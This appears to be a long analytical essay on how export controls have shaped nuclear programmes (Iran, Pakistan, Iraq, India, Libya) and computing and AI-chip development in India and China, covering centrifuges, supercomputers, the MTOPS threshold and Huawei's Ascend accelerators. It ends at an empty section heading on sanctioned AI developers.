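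Iran said in 2020 that it was building a centrifuge assembly plant under the mountain, and Albright and colleagues put its planned output at several thousand machines a year. Bermudez found more building work there in 2026 than at any earlier time (*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, 2026). Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first strikes, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

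## Other countries under nuclear export controls

Iran's first production centrifuges were obsolete before it built them, but they still produced the enriched uranium it wanted. R. Scott Kemp, who teaches nuclear engineering at MIT, thinks nearly any country could do as well without stolen drawings or smuggled parts. If he is right, export controls can delay a determined government by a few years at most. Pakistan, Iraq, India and Libya each tried to get around such controls. Their results suggest that the technology is as simple as Kemp thinks, but that he overestimates countries' ability to develop it.

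### Kemp's argument

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. Kemp also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran (MIT News, *3 Questions*). Thirteen of the 20 countries had no outside help, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA. Kemp found that 14 countries got centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could arguably find today (Nextgov, *Expert*, 2014). Countries that developed their own simple designs took two years on average.

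Kemp reasons that the requirements for making a bomb stay fixed while industry keeps improving. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s. Making one then required the best tools available, but ordinary workshops now have much better ones. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that by 2014 a plant able to supply one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million and need only a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. Such a plant is also small enough to be hard to detect.

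American officials partly anticipated this. Documents at the National Security Archive show that in 1960 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission thought secrecy could protect only the latest advances in centrifuges, and wanted safeguards on exports and controls on the uranium trade as well. The Union Carbide Nuclear Company judged in a study that even an unindustrialised country such as Cuba could succeed within eight years if a larger nation helped. Kemp's estimate is shorter and assumes no such help.

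But the two estimates probably measure different things. Union Carbide expected much of the time to be spent getting large numbers of centrifuges to work together, while Kemp's two years seem to cover only developing a machine. This is similar to the difference between a first-delivery lag and a volume-adjusted lag. Iran took several years to get from its first successful test to its first full cascade, even excluding the suspension it agreed with the Europeans.

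Kemp's sample includes Italy and Sweden, which had advanced engineering industries and good universities, so their success is weak evidence of what Libya could have done. In a later article, summarised in the Nonproliferation Review's *Volume 24 • Numbers 1/2*, Kemp traced the technology through nine countries that became able to make nuclear weapons but are not known to have pursued them at the time. Those histories support the claim that public information is enough for a competent country, but they do not show how many countries are competent.

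Kemp would keep some controls because they force a country to develop centrifuges itself and find its own mistakes, and they make better centrifuges harder to build. But Kemp thinks lasting protection has to come from political efforts to reduce the threats that make governments want a bomb and the prestige they expect from having one.

### Pakistan: a shortcut that took longer

Pakistan began its weapons project in 1972. Its engineers planned to start with a simple centrifuge, but dropped it for the Urenco designs that A. Q. Khan had stolen. According to Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan took it. The plans also did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan could not make many of the parts, so Khan built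 a network of foreign suppliers to get them.

Kemp estimates that the resulting centrifuge took six years to develop, three times the average for simple home-grown designs. On those figures, stealing a better design delayed Pakistan by four years. The comparison may be unfair to Khan, because Pakistan had less industry than many of the countries in the average and might have been slow to build a simple machine too. Montgomery also blames the lack of oversight of Khan and the rivalry between Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes.

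Pakistan succeeded in building a nuclear weapon. In a data set of weapons projects, the political scientist Jacques Hymans counts 18 years from the decision to success, which implies success in 1990, although Pakistan first tested a weapon in 1998. The project's cost is much less clear than the time and secrecy it required.

Khan later sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which made all three easier to watch. Their machines used the same parts, so an order for those parts was a clue to what the buyer was building. By 2000 American and British intelligence knew that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory and had its ship, the BBC China, intercepted.

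Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation because it slowed and exposed the buyers. I think this goes too far. It assumes that the buyers would otherwise have developed simple machines quickly, yet Montgomery stresses how little industry and expertise they had. North Korea also chose the better of Khan's two designs, was probably making the parts itself by 2009, and has no doubt used the machines to enlarge its stockpile. But Montgomery is right that export controls that fail to stop a purchase can still reveal the programme by forcing the buyer to use suspicious channels, a benefit that Kemp's argument tends to obscure.

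### Iraq: ten years and a billion dollars

In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that Iraq was building at Osiraq. Saddam Hussein released Iraq's leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and put him in charge of a dedicated weapons project. Jafar's team tried to enrich uranium electromagnetically, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then given up as too expensive. The method's age helped Iraq, because foreign governments were not looking for anyone to use it.

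In 1985 Iraq's nuclear scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline and blamed another agency, which was run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam then put Kamel in charge of the nuclear programme. According to a review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Kamel abruptly switched the effort from the electromagnetic method to centrifuges. The switch cannot have been complete, because inspectors found electromagnetic equipment after the 1991 Gulf War.

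*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) describes how Hussein Kamel ran Iraq's nuclear weapons program. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long a first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and promised it in one, and Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush that followed, an expensive part cracked on its first test run. By the Gulf War, Iraq had spent $1 billion on the program over ten years and produced no weapons-grade uranium.

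Scholars disagree about how close Iraq came to building a nuclear weapon. Hymans thinks the programme had broken down internally by 1991, leaving well-equipped laboratories but exhausted, divided staff. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi archives and fieldwork, argues in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Both agree that Kamel was wrong when he told Saddam in late 1990 that the programme had nearly succeeded. Nobody can test either forecast, because the war ended the programme.

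According to Braut-Hegghammer, Saddam told Iraq's nuclear scientists not to seek help abroad, and for years they made little progress. In the late 1980s Kamel ignored the rule and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere, and the programme made some progress. The purchases were not the only cause, because the programme had already begun to improve after an internal reorganisation. Still, Iraq's ban on foreign help was in effect a self-imposed embargo and may have delayed the programme by several years, so the case gives little support to the idea that a country does best by developing the technology alone.

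### India's reactors

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, too early to show whether the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules work. When India's project began in 1964, it had ready access to separated fissile material, unlike the other 16 countries in Hymans's data at the start of theirs. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium. After 1974, the loss of foreign help mainly affected India's power stations.

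Canada had been helping India build two heavy-water reactors in Rajasthan. The first took about eight years and entered commercial operation in 1973. Canada withdrew before the second was finished, and Indian engineers completed it in 1981, 13 years after construction began. The next reactor, near Madras, also took 13 years, and the first at Narora took 14. All three took five or six years longer than the reactor completed with Canadian help.

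The embargo probably does not explain all of that. India had started the Madras reactor in 1971 and intended to build it largely by itself, so it would have had to learn the work anyway. It was also short of heavy water, which its own plants were slow to produce.

India's early reactors performed badly, and as late as the mid-1990s its nuclear plants ran at only about 60 percent of capacity. By the early 2000s they were above 80 percent, and Indian engineers were building a larger reactor of their own design at Tarapur, which took them under six years. Like the Soviet Union with computers, India took a long time to get from a first machine to reliable use. But reactor technology, unlike computing, changed slowly, so a reactor that arrived late still produced electricity as useful as anyone else's.

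The delay still held India back. It had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 and had less than 3,000. A shortage of money contributed to the shortfall, but slow construction made that shortage worse, because a reactor that takes 13 years to build ties up money for all that time before it earns any.

India learned to build reactors despite the embargo, but it never found a good substitute for imported uranium. It has little rich ore, and by 2008, after 34 years of embargo, a fuel shortage had reduced its reactors to roughly half of capacity. In September of that year the suppliers exempted India from their rules, and it began to import fuel.

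### Libya: equipment in crates

Libya sought nuclear weapons from 1970 to 2003 and achieved less than any of the other countries. It could not always buy what it wanted. In 1973 the French government blocked its attempt to buy 20 electromagnetic separators from the French company Thomson-CSF, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. In the 1980s a foreign expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm, worked on centrifuges at a Libyan research centre. Braut-Hegghammer found that a decade of this work produced "zero results".

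Libya later bought everything in Khan's catalogue. When inspectors arrived after 2003, they found much of it still in its packing crates. Technicians had left other equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of a Soviet-supplied research reactor. Some Libyan scientists did not come to work, and the government could not easily dismiss them because it had so few. It relied on foreigners, including Egyptians who went on strike in 1977, during a conflict between Libya and Egypt, and apparently won better conditions.

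Braut-Hegghammer describes the spending on equipment as enormous but gives no total. She traces the failure to Muammar Gaddafi's dismantling of most state institutions in the 1970s, which left nobody able to plan or check a complicated project. Montgomery suggests another reason, that Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip. Libya gave up the programme in December 2003 after an agreement with the United States and Britain. Cirincione and Prasad report in *One Year Later in Libya* (2004) that foreign officials then inspected ten previously undisclosed sites and removed or destroyed all the key components.

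Even Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked the institutions to run a research programme, and that export controls can make this weakness worse. Kemp expects such countries to be a small minority, whereas Hymans thinks they have become typical.

### Why projects slowed down

Hymans found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that later nuclear weapons projects took longer and succeeded less often than earlier ones, the opposite of what would be expected if the weapons had become easier to make. All seven countries that launched a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten countries have launched one since, and three of them succeeded, after an average of 17 years.

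| Country | Start | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Gave up in a deal with the US and Britain |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Gave up under American pressure |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Succeeded |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Succeeded, and later disarmed |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Gave up; short of specialists |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Gave up; relations with neighbours had improved |
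| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Succeeded |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Stopped by the Gulf War |
| Iran | 1985 | – | No bomb so far |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Israel bombed its suspected reactor |

The dates come from Hymans, who warns that all such lists are unreliable. The average of 17 years is also based on only three successes, which ranged from five to 29 years.

Hymans blames bad management for failed nuclear weapons projects. These projects need large numbers of scientists and engineers to cooperate, take initiative and admit mistakes, and they do this only if their superiors respect their professional judgement. Since the mid-1960s, most of the governments trying to build a bomb have been in developing countries with weak institutions, where nothing stops a ruler from interfering. Money does not fix this, as Iraq and Libya had oil and still failed, while China succeeded even though it went through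 a famine during its project.

Export controls are a rival explanation for the slowdown in nuclear projects. Hymans replies that the slowdown began about 20 years before controls became formidable in the 1990s, when governments lengthened the control lists and began to enforce them seriously. This timing counts against controls as the main cause, but they may still have contributed, because suppliers were already blocking some sales in 1973, as France's refusal to sell to Libya shows.

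The failure rate is weaker evidence for Hymans than it looks. South Korea, Iraq and Syria stopped because of foreign pressure or force, and Brazil perhaps because it had less need for a bomb. Only Libya and Yugoslavia are fairly clear cases of countries that could not build one. The countries still trying were also less capable on average, because most industrial states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 1970 and did not seek a bomb. South Africa, which had a strong industrial base, needed only five years to build one.

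But slowness alone is a good reply to Kemp, because a slow project gives other governments time to act. No negotiation could have stopped a project as fast as the Soviet one, which took four years, but Libya's lasted long enough for its government to change its mind. In a symposium on Hymans's book, the naval analyst Michael Chase argues that if dictators struggle to build a bomb, other countries have ample time for diplomacy and do not need to attack or give in to blackmail (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*). Forecasters have often expected bombs too soon. In the 1990s most official American and Israeli estimates were that Iran would get a bomb by 2000, and forecasters later moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015.

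This is consistent with what Kemp says about the machines. Kemp and Hymans agree that a lack of equipment was seldom the main obstacle, and both put more faith in politics than in supply controls. They disagree about how many governments can organise the work.

### Does bad management explain the Soviet lag?

Like Gustafson and others who studied Soviet industry, Hymans traces failure to the buyer's own organisation. The Soviet bomb is hard to reconcile with his theory, because Stalin's government was extremely coercive and still ran one of the fastest weapons projects in history. Drawing on the historian David Holloway, Hymans answers that Soviet physicists kept their professional autonomy inside the police state. The Soviet Union also had a functioning bureaucracy, which Hymans considers good at "big science" but bad at many other things.

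In the same symposium, Matthew Fuhrmann argues that the Soviet case supports Hymans's claim that scientists work well when their superiors respect them, but undermines his claim that the type of state determines whether they get that respect. Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies and that exceptional people can overcome them, as General Nie Rongzhen did by shielding China's nuclear scientists from Mao. That is reasonable history, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because somebody can probably find such a person whenever a badly governed country succeeds.

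Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, thinks industrial capacity deserves more of the blame. Iraq's scientists achieved little from 1981 to 1987, when Saddam mostly left them alone, so the programme was failing before Kamel's bullying began. Kampani also asks why the same regime managed to produce missiles and chemical weapons. Part of the reason may be that these were easier to make, since Iraq's best-known missiles were modified Soviet ones.

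Kampani's explanation fits Soviet computers better than Hymans's does. Lebedev had enough freedom to design the BESM-6 and to argue against copying IBM. The worst problems came later, in the factories, and respect for scientists would not have fixed problems such as the poor metal at the Yerevan memory plant.

A bomb project can avoid most of these problems because it needs only a few plants, and a government can give them the best engineers and first claim on scarce materials. Ordinary factories had to make computers that worked for ordinary customers, and a government cannot give all of them priority. This is how the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb in four years and later fall 11 or 12 years behind in mainframes.

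## Supercomputers and chips refused to India and China

A government can give a supercomputer special priority, as it can a bomb project. India built one within a few years of the United States refusing to sell it a Cray. About a year after the United States blocked sales of Intel processors to China's leading supercomputer centres, China built the world's fastest supercomputer. If James Lewis is right, such refusals should also create industries that would not otherwise have existed. India did not develop a chip industry, and China was already funding much of its own before the refusals began.

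### India's Cray and PARAM

In the mid-1980s the United States refused to sell India a Cray X-MP with two processors. Kuvelkar (2019) says in *C-DAC's PARAM* that India needed the machine for weather forecasting, and according to Down To Earth's *Giga-hit or mega-flop?* (2015), Washington gave possible military use as its reason. The United States did sell India a smaller X-MP with one processor, which the national weather centre in New Delhi began using in 1989.

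The government responded by setting up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1987–88 to build an Indian supercomputer. C-DAC's engineers linked many ordinary processors rather than copy the Cray, which got its speed from one or two very fast processors made of special circuits. They used the T800 transputer, a British chip with built-in connections for exchanging data with its neighbours. C-DAC delivered the first PARAM 8000, with 64 transputers, in August 1991. A full machine had 256 and could in theory do a billion calculations a second, or 1 gigaflops.

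In practice it managed 100 to 200 million, according to EncycloReader. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because part of almost any program has to run in sequence. If a fraction *s* of the work cannot be divided, *n* processors speed up the whole job by this factor:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)*

Even if only 2 percent of a program's work cannot be divided among processors, a machine with 256 processors runs it just 42 times as fast as one processor would, or about a sixth of the machine's theoretical speed. Passing data between processors slows it further.

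The refused Cray had a theoretical peak of about 470 million calculations a second. PARAM's was only about twice that, so the often-repeated claim that it was 28 times as powerful cannot be right. Because the Cray usually ran closer to its peak, it would probably have been faster for most work. PARAM roughly matched the single-processor Cray that India already had for programs that could be split efficiently among its processors.

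Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) puts the development of PARAM at 370 million rupees and 300 person-years, when an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees. The money also paid for a design that C-DAC could build again, and later customers paid around $350,000 per machine. But there were only about 14 customers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. At that price they would have brought in about $5 million, or half the cost of one advanced Cray.

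C-DAC survived and kept building supercomputers. Its 1998 machine, the PARAM 10000, could do 100 billion calculations a second, and Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer* describes a faster successor that customers could order. C-DAC typically built these machines around standard components, and the processors were foreign. Its PARAM Siddhi-AI, launched in 2020, runs on Nvidia chips.

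The refusal probably created C-DAC. Another Indian laboratory had built a small parallel computer in 1986, so some engineers were already interested, but India had no project of C-DAC's size until it failed to get the Cray. An embargo protects local makers only from competition with the products it covers. This one covered finished supercomputers, so India could still import processors and no processor industry followed.

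### The MTOPS threshold

PARAM exposed a weakness in the American rules, which became more serious as ordinary chips improved. In the 1990s the United States decided which computers needed a licence by calculating their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processor the score was roughly:

*MTOPS = millions of operations a second × (1/3 + word length in bits ÷ 96)*

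A 64-bit processor got full credit for its speed and a 32-bit one got two-thirds. If several processors shared a memory, officials counted the fastest in full and each of the others at 75 percent, so a computer with four processors of 500 MTOPS each scored 1,625. In 1996 the limit for military buyers in countries such as India, China and Russia was 2,000, so they could buy that computer without a licence.

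Buyers could also order ten permitted machines and connect them with network cables, because the rule scored each machine as the exporter sold it. Researchers at NASA had shown how in 1994 by building a cluster of 16 ordinary PCs. Ten linked machines are less useful than one machine ten times as fast, for the reason that held PARAM back, but the difference is small for some work. A codebreaker can give each computer different keys to try, and a forecaster can give each one a different region.

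The other problem was that the threshold stayed the same while chips improved. In the CEPA article, Lewis recalls a 1999 television advertisement in which tanks surround a "dangerous" Mac, with Apple mocking a rule that treated its new desktop computer as a weapon. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the 1996 level, and in 2006 it stopped using the measure.

American officials seem to have learned from this. Their first rules on AI chips, in October 2022, limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips as well as how fast it could calculate. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as its banned A100 but had connections a third slower. A year later the government dropped the connection test and tightened the limits on calculation.

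### Sunway TaihuLight

China's Tianhe-2, which ran on Intel processors, became the world's fastest computer in 2013. The National University of Defense Technology, which built it, planned to roughly double its speed with newer Intel processors. In 2015 the US Commerce Department refused Intel a licence to supply the university and three supercomputer centres, saying their machines had contributed to nuclear weapons work.

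In June 2016 a different Chinese institute unveiled Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi. It reached 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations a second) on the standard ranking test, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2, and remained the world's fastest until June 2018. It contained 40,960 Chinese SW26010 processors, each with 260 cores, and cost about 1.8 billion yuan, or $270 million.

Washington's refusal to allow Intel chip sales to China came too late to have caused the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer, because nobody designs a processor and builds 40,960 of them in a year. An earlier Sunway supercomputer had used a 16-core Chinese processor from the same line in 2011. Observers widely believe that the first chips in the line borrowed from the Alpha, a processor made by DEC, whose minicomputers the Soviet bloc had copied. The Chinese government had also planned machines of about 100 petaflops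 before the refusal.

Tianhe-2 is a better test because it lost its supplier. Its builders replaced the Intel accelerators with their own chip, the Matrix-2000. They presented it in July 2015, three months after the refusal became public, so they must have started on it earlier. The upgrade was ready around the end of 2017, about two years late, and brought the machine's theoretical speed to the planned 100 petaflops. The refusal probably turned a reserve design into the main one and delayed the upgrade by up to two years.

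TaihuLight was also less capable than its ranking suggests. The ranking test solves a dense set of equations, which lets a processor reuse each piece of data many times. Many scientific programs constantly fetch new data from memory, and TaihuLight's memory was too slow to keep its cores busy. It first reached 0.37 petaflops, or 0.3 percent of its theoretical peak, on a test that imitates such programs. Japan's K computer of 2011 was about a ninth as fast on the ranking test but beat TaihuLight on this one. Each of TaihuLight's SW26010 processors had 32 gigabytes of memory, about an eighth of a gigabyte per core.

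Software was the other difficulty. Most of the cores had no ordinary cache, the small fast memory that a processor fills automatically, so programmers had to write the instructions for moving data in and out themselves. Programs written for Intel machines needed extensive rewriting. Teams that did this work on TaihuLight won the main prize in supercomputing in 2016 and 2017, for simulations of the atmosphere and of an earthquake. So much rewriting is practical for a laboratory with one important program, but not for a company with thousands of ordinary ones.

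China continued to build supercomputers with its own processors. According to The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US*, two later machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, use more power than their American counterparts. But Chinese companies kept buying Intel and AMD processors for their servers because those were still on sale. As in India, the refusal covered too little of the market to give local chipmakers many new customers.

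### Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip

In May 2019 the United States barred American firms from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, without a licence. In 2020 it extended the ban to foreign factories that use American equipment. Huawei designed its own phone chips, but TSMC of Taiwan, the world's leading contract chipmaker, made them until the rules stopped it in September 2020.

Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which also came under American restrictions that year. Lithography machines print a chip's pattern on silicon with light, and SMIC lacked the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it sell one to China. SMIC had older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose 193-nanometre light is too coarse to print the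 finest patterns in one step. They can print these patterns in several steps, shifting the pattern slightly each time, a method called multipatterning. Each extra step takes time and adds a risk of misalignment.

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made in this way. ("7-nanometre" names a generation of manufacturing processes and no longer measures any part of the chip.) TSMC had first produced 7-nanometre phone chips in volume in 2018, including one for Huawei, so the first-delivery lag was about five years. Huawei's best phone of 2020 had used a more advanced 5-nanometre chip from TSMC.

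The phone chip went into mass production, however, and Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). Soviet chipmakers never followed a first delivery with anything like that volume. SMIC had advantages they lacked, including legally bought Western machines and a co-chief executive who had been a senior research manager at TSMC. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, think Huawei arguably came back from the sanctions stronger than before, which is plausible for phones.

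### The Ascend accelerators

AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, are larger than phone chips and much harder to make. Huawei's current ones belong to its Ascend 950 series. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, does about half as many calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, according to Epoch AI, a research group. The research group also compares it with the B300, which Nvidia was selling in 2026:

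| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 4-bit precision (petaflops) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 |
| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Teraflops per dollar | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Gigabytes a second per dollar | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Huawei is well behind Nvidia on computing power, but its chips offer as much memory bandwidth for the money, which matters more for running models than for training them. The Huawei price used in this comparison is a guess and may be too high. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the company's expected sales for the year at $12 billion, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million accelerators. These figures imply an average price of $8,000, although many of the accelerators are a cheaper model. The comparison also leaves out software. CANN, Huawei's software for running models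 on its Ascend chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but went back to Nvidia.

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, noticed that Huawei's own plans gave the 950 series less processing power than the Ascend 910C of 2025, and suspected that SMIC was struggling. The drop seems to have occurred because TSMC, in Taiwan, had made the earlier chips. In 2023 and 2024 it produced nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for a Chinese firm that was secretly buying them for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that these dies gave China the computing power of about a million H100s. That is more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

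With dies from TSMC, Huawei's engineers produced a chip that was about four-fifths as fast as an H100 on paper and, by DeepSeek's estimate, 60 percent as good in use. Their next chip, with dies from SMIC, fell to half an H100. This suggests that Huawei is held back by lost access, since it absorbed what TSMC supplied very well, whereas the Soviet Union's problem was mostly absorption, as at the Yerevan memory factory.

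The Ascend 960 is the first chip Huawei has planned that would outperform Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but better memory. Huawei's 2025 schedule put the chip in late 2027, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version has since been moved forward by nine months. If Huawei meets the new date, it will lag the H100 by a little over four years instead of five. Epoch AI expects a lag of three to four years until at least 2030. Chris Miller thought copying kept the Soviet Union's lag constant, but Huawei's lag is also roughly constant even though it designs its own chips. The performance gap is still growing, from about seven times today to more than 17 times in 2027.

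One response is to connect more chips, as C-DAC did. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 accelerators into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans systems of 8,192. In a network that large, data often crosses several shared links to reach a distant chip, so programmers have to keep most traffic between nearby chips. The systems also use a lot of electricity, which China has in abundance. But accelerators are scarce and expensive in China, whereas buyers could get around the MTOPS threshold because weaker chips were cheap and plentiful.

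### Memory, yield and output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators will equal about 880,000 H100s and that Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million in 2026, which would put Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Such estimates are rough. For 2025, estimates of Huawei's production ranged from the American government's 200,000 chips to Epoch AI's 800,000. McGuire deliberately assumed the high figure of 800,000 and still found Huawei far behind. Huawei makes about four-fifths of China's AI computing power, so the national total is somewhat higher.

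The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, and Huawei has been using them up. Epoch AI divides its 2026 output like this:

| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
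|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smugglers |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

About a third of the units depend on foreign memory. These units account for more than two-fifths of the computing power because the 910C is the fastest of the three chips. The stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, although Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly. In an optimistic forecast for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, which is still less than Nvidia makes now.

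SMIC's capacity to make processors seems to be less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and calculated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. The number that work depends on Huawei's yield, which *How Far Behind Is China in the AI Race?* reports rose from 20 to 40 percent by early 2025, with a target of 60. The companies do not publish yields, so outsiders cannot check those numbers.

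Large dies make the yield problem worse, as they did for Soviet microprocessors. Suppose 70 percent of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same rate of flaws, only 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies, the size used in the 910C, would work, and 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei probably chose dies of about 400 square millimetres for the 950 series for this reason.

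### China's chip-making tools

China cannot make much denser chips without better lithography. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last through 2030 because it does not think Chinese-made advanced lithography machines will be ready before then.

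In 2025 SMIC began testing a Chinese-made DUV machine. That December, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine that filled most of a factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Either date would mark only the first working chips. ASML had EUV prototypes in the 2000s and needed more than a decade to turn them into machines that factories could rely on.

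Huawei is also trying to do without EUV by stacking two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Most of the equipment for joining the layers is free of export controls, and China has long experience of packaging chips. Huawei says the technique increased transistor density in its 2026 phone chip by 54 percent, but the company does not plan to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030. Both layers have to work, so if 70 percent of phone dies are good, about half of the two-layer stacks will work. For dies of 800 square millimetres, about 1 percent of the stacks would work. Nvidia expects to stack its processors in 2028, with much denser layers.

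The controls probably led Huawei to pursue stacking earlier and more aggressively than it otherwise would have, but they have not yet given it an advantage in stacking.

### Nvidia chips in China

Chinese companies have had alternatives to Huawei's chips. They bought weakened Nvidia chips that American rules allowed, smuggled better ones and rented others abroad. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. A rule for reviewing these sales case by case followed in January 2026, and the American government collects a 25 percent tariff on the chips on their way to China.

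Beijing then kept most of the H200s out. In early November 2026 about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). They would add about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that American rules of 16 November bar advanced chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers.

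### What China was already planning

Because Beijing intervened, the H200 sales did not show whether Chinese chipmakers could survive without an embargo, but there is some evidence that many customers would have chosen Nvidia. By the end of October the price of an eight-chip H200 server on China's unofficial market had tripled in a year, to over 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. At list price, those orders came to over $35 billion, nearly three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026. Huawei sells everything it can make because Nvidia's chips are scarce. If they were freely available, Huawei would probably lose many of its customers.

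McGuire argued in December 2025 that China was refusing Nvidia's weaker H20 chip mainly to bargain for better ones. That looks less likely now that China has been offered better chips and turned most of them away. The researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing prefers to build demand for its own industry. China's government is now giving that industry the protection from foreign competition that Lewis warned would come from American controls.

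Much of that industry predates the controls. SMIC was founded in 2000 and Huawei's chip design arm in 2004. The state began funding Chinese lithography and other chip-making tools in the 2000s. A national chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, when Chinese firms could still buy almost any chip. Huawei announced its first Ascend accelerators in October 2018, seven months before the American ban, and released CANN the same year.

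The controls seem to have accelerated China's spending on chips. The state chip fund raised 204 billion yuan in its second round, in 2019, and 344 billion in its third, in 2024. But China also invested heavily in older kinds of chip that foreign companies still sell it freely, so the controls don't explain all of the increase. The clearest changes are in who buys Chinese chips and who makes them. China's biggest internet companies now order Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei, which once left production to TSMC, is building its own factories. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still design accelerators, and they would be better because TSMC would make them.

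## What the precedents suggest about sanctioned AI developers

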